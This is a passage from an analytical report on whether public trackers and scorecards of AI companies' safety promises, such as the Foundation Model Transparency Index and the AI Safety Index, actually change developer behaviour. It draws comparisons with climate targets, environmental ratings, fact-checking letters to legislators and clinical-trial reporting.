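These changes remove most of the objection. Anthropic's ambition hasn't hurt it much on real scorecards that use common criteria. It still came first in the summer 2026 index, months after dropping its pause commitment. Stein-Perlman's deeper worry is harder to address. He thought most safety policies were so weak or vague that a company could comply with them and still be unsafe. He also thought people should pay more attention to whether companies are on track to be safe, and a tracker of promises can't replace that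 assessment.

### Telling gaming from honest revision

A company should be able to correct a bad policy, and AI changes fast enough that any detailed policy will need correcting. The most useful evidence is what the company knew and did around the time of the change. For version 3.0, the evidence is mixed:

| Evidence | Would suggest gaming | Anthropic's version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change comes just before the promise would cost something | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that one threshold was getting harder to rule out; Karnofsky had pushed for changes for about a year |
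| Openness | The company hides the change or calls it minor | Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite, gave reasons and kept the old versions online |
| Earlier assurances | The company let people believe the promise was firm | Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave this impression |
| Replacement | Nothing that outsiders can check | Dated Risk Reports and an annual outside review, but non-binding goals |
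| Conduct | Existing safeguards get weaker | Williams and Freund found no reduction in existing safeguards |

The timing is the most suspicious part. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, but admitted that it was increasingly difficult to be confident about this. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold, leaving only a higher one. In Anthropic's favour, it had already done some of the required work in a report it had just published on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

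Version 3.0 looks more like an open withdrawal than gaming. The narrowing of the security standard in May 2025 is closer to gaming, because Anthropic presented the change as minor and made it just before the standard took effect.

A company's record of admitting small failures also helps a tracker judge whether the company is honest. Anthropic gave good evidence of honesty in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, which outsiders would probably never have noticed. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. A three-day delay required a far smaller extension, so a tracker should record the change as a weakening even if the reason was sound.

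Changes that always make things easier for a company are more suspicious than a mix in which some make things harder. Anthropic's changes since February 2026 have been mixed. One, for example, gave the trust new power over outside reviews. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious just because it can't achieve them, and to keep old roadmaps online. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals. One was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. The promise will be better tested when Anthropic is about to miss a goal, and anyone will be able to check the result by comparing the old roadmap with the new one.

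## Do public records change what developers do?

A tracker can be accurate and hard to game and still have no effect on developers. Evidence of an effect has to show that a developer changed what it does and would not have done so without the tracker. A new document counts for less than a new practice, unless the developer had promised to publish something. If Google starts releasing its test results a month earlier, outsiders learn more, but Google may be testing its models as before.

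Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the tracker, so researchers need a comparison. The best method is to choose at random which people or companies to monitor or warn, because the groups then differ only by chance. A good substitute is an outside event that brings scrutiny to some companies for reasons unrelated to their own plans, such as a rating agency widening its coverage. Comparing a company before and after scrutiny begins is much weaker, because laws, competitors and the company's own models change over the same period. Nearly all the evidence on AI developers comes from before-and-after comparisons.

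For a record to change what a developer does, somebody also has to act on it. The Future of Life Institute describes its AI Safety Index as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", but a bad reputation puts little pressure on a developer unless it affects something the developer needs. Researchers might refuse to work for the developer, or its staff might push for changes. Business customers might ask for evidence of safety before they buy, and investors might worry about lawsuits. Regulators might open an investigation or turn a scorecard's criteria into law.

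### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers' openness on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. They wrote in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they wanted to encourage developers to share more information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), seems to be the latest edition.

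| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Top score | Indicators | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The rise in scores in 2024 is probably the best evidence that a public record has changed anything at AI developers. For that year's index, the researchers asked companies to write reports on all 100 indicators, and the companies made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) counts this new information as a significant part of their scores. The companies published it in reports written for the index, so they probably would not have released it then without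 the index.

Most of what the companies disclosed described things they already did. Several clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, and others revealed their computing power or explained how they enforce their usage policies. Some companies also made a small change in practice by setting up internal processes for preparing their reports.

The security of model weights is a useful example because two groups of researchers have studied it. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing relevant by the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies described how they protect their weights, and they say the index prompted some of these disclosures. Only six companies are in both studies, so the counts are not directly comparable. A company could also earn the index's point for this by describing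 protections it had used for years.

In the 2025 edition, the researchers sent each company its provisional scores and invited a reply. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. Some of those points came from already public information that the researchers had missed, so the average gain from new disclosure was less than 9.71 points.

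### Why the scores fell in 2025

Much of the drop from 58 to 41 may come from a harder test rather than from companies becoming less open. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 edition also added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last with 14 points.

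Looking at the same companies each year removes the second problem. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum have been in every edition. The earlier scores in this table follow from the 2025 scores and the changes that Wan and colleagues report:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
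| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

The average score is back where it started, although a score of 38 on the newer indicators probably represents more openness than 38 did in 2023. Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used and published no technical report for Llama 4. Even AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, stopped disclosing how much energy it used for training. A company decides what to disclose each time it releases a model, so information it publishes under pressure one year can be missing the next.

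Companies also became less willing to take part. The researchers contacted 19 companies for the 2024 edition, and 14 wrote reports. For the 2025 edition, they contacted 23, and seven did. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

By contrast, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history, and Writer's rose from 56 to 72. Wan and colleagues see these two companies and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives. But all three sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know where training data came from before they build on a model, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so having business customers can't be the whole explanation. The index and customer demand may work together, since IBM can show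 its customers a high score.

The companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, but they were probably more open to begin with. They averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others, on six indicators that anyone can check without the company's help, such as whether it publishes its terms of use.

The index may also have affected developers through lawmakers. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 edition influenced the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the EU's rules. Even developers that ignore their scores could have to disclose some of the same information.

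### Safety frameworks and the Seoul deadline

Of the sixteen original signatories in Seoul, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had safety frameworks when they promised to publish one. Seven more are on a list METR compiled shortly after the deadline: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs between 1 February 2025 and the deadline on 10 February. The remaining six of the sixteen signatories had published no framework for severe risks.

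Four large companies are unlikely to have finished such similar documents in the same ten days by chance, so the promise and its deadline almost certainly affected the timing. This is much weaker evidence that trackers had an effect. The Midas Project launched its Seoul tracker only after xAI's draft had appeared. The companies may have expected somebody to check, but they also had to face two governments, a summit full of officials, and rivals who had already published.

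The months after the deadline are a better test of tracking, because by then METR's list and the Midas Project's grades had shown which companies were late. METR listed twelve published frameworks in early 2025 and still counted twelve in December. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Mistral AI and Z.ai, both original signatories, still had none, after more than a year of public criticism. They can't easily argue that their models aren't advanced enough for the promise to apply, since the institute counts both among the nine leading companies it grades.

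Companies that already had frameworks did extend them. The institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Wan and colleagues give the example of Google adding harmful manipulation, a systemic risk under the EU's code of practice, to its framework. Scorecards may have helped by pointing out gaps, but the legal deadlines are a simpler explanation for why five competitors revised their documents at around the same time.

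### Grades and survey replies

The AI Safety Index first appeared in November 2024, and the July 2026 edition was its fourth. Of the eight companies in both of the latest two editions, seven scored lower in the newer one and only Meta scored higher. The average for all eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39, on a scale that goes up to 4.3. There is therefore no sign of a general improvement, but the drop doesn't prove that safety got worse, because the institute also changed the panel and added two indicators. The companies might have done even worse without the index, but we can't tell from the scores.

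The institute also advises each company on how to improve, which allows a more precise test. The Future of Life Institute's advice from December 2025 can be compared with what it wrote seven months later:

| Advice in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta should complete the institute's survey | Meta completed it |
| Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek should complete the survey | Neither did |
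| Meta should strengthen protections for whistleblowers | The institute repeated the advice |
| Anthropic should replace qualitative risk thresholds with quantitative ones | The institute repeated the advice |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI should make their thresholds measurable | The institute repeated the advice |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai should publish a safety framework | None of them had |

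Meta filled in the institute's survey, which was the only piece of advice that a company clearly followed and also the easiest. The index probably prompted the reply, since Meta had no other reason to complete the survey. Companies get credit on the index for replying, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in the winter edition.

However, the number of companies that replied stayed at five, out of eight for the winter edition and nine for the summer one, because xAI stopped replying when Meta started. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, doesn't seem to expect grades to be enough. When he discussed the winter results with Fortune (2025), he blamed a lack of regulation.

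### Corrections after criticism

Developers sometimes change a document soon after somebody criticises it. These cases are easier to interpret than a company's overall grade because the criticism and the change concern the same thing. Each still has another possible explanation:

| What the developer did | What had happened before | Another explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI added missing test results to the o1 system card | Zvi Mowshowitz had written about the problem | OpenAI may have planned to update the card anyway | Disclosure |
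| Anthropic clarified one of its capability thresholds in version 3.1 of its policy | Readers had pointed out that the wording was ambiguous | Staff may have noticed the ambiguity themselves | Wording |
| Anthropic promised to publish its whistleblowing policy | The Future of Life Institute had asked companies about such policies | California was about to introduce legal protections for whistleblowers | Disclosure, once Anthropic publishes |
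| OpenAI included a section on misalignment in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card | The Midas Project had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex | A newer model may have needed a fuller assessment | Disclosure, and perhaps testing |

Anthropic's clarification is the most convincing of the four, because it came quickly and settled the exact question readers had raised. OpenAI's correction of the o1 card is also quite convincing, because companies rarely have another reason to draw attention to an incomplete safety report.

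None of these changes delayed a model or added a safeguard that outsiders could confirm. No developer seems to have withdrawn any of the four releases that the Midas Project considered breaches.

It is also hard to tell from a list of corrections how often criticism works, because people remember the complaints that succeeded. The Midas Project or another watchdog could find out by logging every complaint it sends, with the date, the change it asked for and what the company did within, say, 90 days. Four corrections would be encouraging if the watchdog had sent ten complaints, but not if it had sent 200.

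### What happened when companies missed their climate targets

Evidence from other fields is stronger, partly because there are far more companies to study. Climate targets are the closest match to AI developers' promises, since most are voluntary and have a deadline. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions were due in 2020. They used disclosures to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from companies, and searched for news coverage of each outcome.

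| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped mentioning it and never disclosed the result. Some of these companies had replaced the target with a more ambitious one. But among the disappeared targets whose results the researchers could work out from the company's own emissions data, 63.2% would have failed. A tracker that counted only admitted failures would have missed most of the problem cases.

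Jiang and colleagues then examined what happened to companies that missed their targets. Compared with companies that met theirs, those that failed saw no significant change in media sentiment, environmental ratings or environmental proposals from shareholders. Their share prices did not react significantly either. The original announcements, made years earlier, had improved both media sentiment and environmental ratings.

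This null result for missed targets doesn't show that tracking is useless, because hardly anyone was tracking them. The news covered only three failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. In the days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2% worse, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two companies are too few to establish anything, since share prices move for many reasons. The bad publicity also fell on companies that had told the truth, since all three had admitted their failures in their own reports.

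Companies that received more media coverage of their emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to let them disappear. Scrutiny may have helped, though companies with good records may also attract more coverage. However, more targets disappeared in countries that required environmental disclosure, perhaps because companies there found it safer to drop a target than to report a failure.

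Many companies disclose climate targets despite the lack of penalties. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of the targets are at risk.

### Companies that received poor ratings

The emissions study looked at what happened to companies that missed targets. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied whether companies behave differently once somebody rates them, which is closer to the question about trackers. They used environmental ratings by KLD, an agency whose customers were investors looking for socially responsible companies.

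Chatterji and Toffel studied what happened when the rating agency KLD expanded its coverage. Simply comparing rated and unrated companies would have been misleading, because an agency may choose to rate large or controversial ones. Their sample included nearly 600 American companies, according to a summary by Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch website on sustainable business. Environmental performance later improved more at companies that had received poor initial ratings than at the others.

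This is good evidence that a bad rating can change practice, though companies with unusually bad results often improve anyway, because one unusually bad year is rarely followed by another. Comparing them with similar companies that remained unrated reduces this problem. Chatterji and Toffel also predicted that the response would be strongest where improvement was cheap. Their working paper, *Shamed and Able*, describes these companies as both shamed by a rating and able to improve.

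Sharkey and Bromley also studied KLD's ratings, and measured the pounds of toxic chemicals that companies released each year. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they found that companies responded to being rated, regardless of the rating they received. Having more rated competitors also affected companies, including unrated ones. If AI developers react similarly, comparing tracked and untracked developers could underestimate a tracker's effect, because the untracked ones would change too.

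Companies gave less to charity after a rating agency labelled them generous, according to a study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022). The researchers suspect that managers feared the extra attention and didn't want shareholders to think they were giving money away. Investors and analysts did penalise companies with favourable ratings. An AI developer at the top of a safety ranking might have similar worries if its investors thought it was being too cautious.

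### Warning letters to legislators

The study with the strongest design is an experiment on politicians. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) randomly divided 1,169 state legislators in nine American states into three groups before the November 2012 election. One group received three letters about how a bad fact-check could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. The second received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the third received nothing. All nine states had a local branch of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the threat was realistic.

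The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them:

| Outcome before the election | Warned about fact-checks | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warnings roughly halved the chance that somebody would publicly question a legislator's accuracy. Warned legislators did not receive less press coverage or publish fewer web pages, so they don't seem to have simply communicated less, though they may have made fewer specific claims.

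The numbers are very small, however. A third of the legislators received the warnings, so if the letters had no effect, about nine of the 27 cases would have been in that group. There were five, so the result depends on about four legislators. The combined difference had a one-sided p-value of 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the expected direction about 3% of the time. A two-sided test, which also allows for warnings making politicians less accurate, would give about 0.056 and miss the usual threshold of 0.05. PolitiFact ratings on their own did not differ significantly.

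Nyhan and Reifler say they tested a reminder about fact-checkers, not the creation of a fact-checking organisation. A later study tried a similar treatment and measured the accuracy of legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. According to a University of Macau seminar notice (2023), the study found "limited evidence" of an effect, even among legislators in areas where local media had recently partnered with fact-checkers.

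Trackers would do better to write to companies before a deadline. Most publish a verdict afterwards, when the company can no longer keep its promise on time.

### Software that finds unreported clinical trials

Researchers who run clinical trials are supposed to publish the results, and public registries list when each trial ended. Software can therefore find missing results without interpreting vague wording. It could check whether an AI developer has published a safety framework in much the same way.

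*The TrialsTracker* (2016) describes a program that looks for the results of clinical trials completed since January 2006. It found no results for 11,714 of 25,927 trials, or 45.2%. The share was 27.2% for industry-sponsored trials and 56.4% for those of a large group of other sponsors. The program also ranks sponsors by name. Sanofi, a drug company, ranked first for missing results, with 285 of its 435 trials unreported.

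These figures don't show whether the tracker reduced the problem they measure. Showing that would require comparing sponsors that the tracker publicly listed with similar ones that it didn't. A fall in the percentage over time wouldn't be enough, because new laws or research funders' rules could also cause it.

The evidence on legal duties is better. A 2007 US law required sponsors to register many clinical trials and report their results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of approved neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the law applied. Sponsors had reported results for 10 of the 101 earlier trials and all 41 of the later ones. This was also a before-and-after comparison, but other changes are unlikely to explain such a large jump. However, the companies had an unusually strong reason to comply, because they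 needed the regulator's approval to sell the drugs.

Many sponsors did very little where no such duty applied. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results on the US registry in October 2020. Only four of them came under the US legal requirement, though the number may have been higher because a court had recently extended the law to older trials and the tracking tool did not yet reflect this. Even so, reporting most of these results was good practice rather than a legal requirement.

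### Which of these conditions apply to AI developers?

Publicity is the condition that AI developers meet best. Most missed climate targets had no consequences, partly because nobody heard about them, but journalists follow AI developers closely. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that covered its winter index. Lack of awareness therefore probably doesn't explain why companies have not acted on most of the institute's advice.

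Compliance with AI safety commitments is often harder to measure than pollution. A company that gets a poor rating for pollution can count the pounds of chemicals it releases and reduce them, and anyone can see the difference. AI developers and their critics often disagree about what a safety threshold means or whether a model has reached it. If a company can easily dispute a bad grade, the grade puts less pressure on it to change. Trackers are likely to have more effect on promises to publish something by a date, because those are easy to check.

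Competition makes it much harder for public records to influence promises that require a sacrifice. A drug company can report a trial without stopping its next one, but a developer that pauses may lose its lead. Chatterji and Toffel expected companies to respond most where improvement is easy, which fits what has happened in AI. Meta answered a survey and Anthropic clarified a definition, while four leading developers weakened their promises to pause. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to aim for high ones. If so, rankings would mainly improve the worst performers, although xAI and Mistral AI seem willing to stay near the bottom.

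New laws can make public records more powerful, but they also make the records' effect harder to measure. California's attorney general can use a tracker's findings as a lead in a case under SB 53. If developers then improve, it will be difficult to separate the tracker's effect from that of the threat of fines. The next edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index may help. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties possible since August 2026, but it requires little other public disclosure. If companies become more open about training data but stay secretive about how people use their models, the law is more likely to be the cause. An improvement in both would be more consistent with pressure from the index, though customers could also have asked for the information.

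The small number of companies is the biggest obstacle to better evidence. Suppose researchers sent warnings to five of ten developers, chosen at random, and four of the five then kept a particular promise, compared with two of the other five. The warnings would seem to have doubled the success rate. But suppose they had no effect, and the same six companies would have kept the promise anyway. The chance that at least four of those six would happen to be in the warned group is:

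P = (C(6,4) × C(4,1) + C(6,5) × C(4,0)) / C(10,5) = (60 + 6) / 252 = 0.26

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k companies from n. A result this strong would occur by chance about one time in four.

A tracker could run a better experiment by randomising promises instead of companies. Two months before each deadline, it could toss a coin to decide whether to tell the developer by letter that it will publish the outcome. It would then compare the share of promises that developers kept on time with and without a letter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%, it would need about 150 promises in each group, and probably more because one company's promises tend to succeed or fail together. A letter about one promise might also remind the company of its others, which would make the measured effect too small. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI developers, but it would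 cost little more than the tracking itself.
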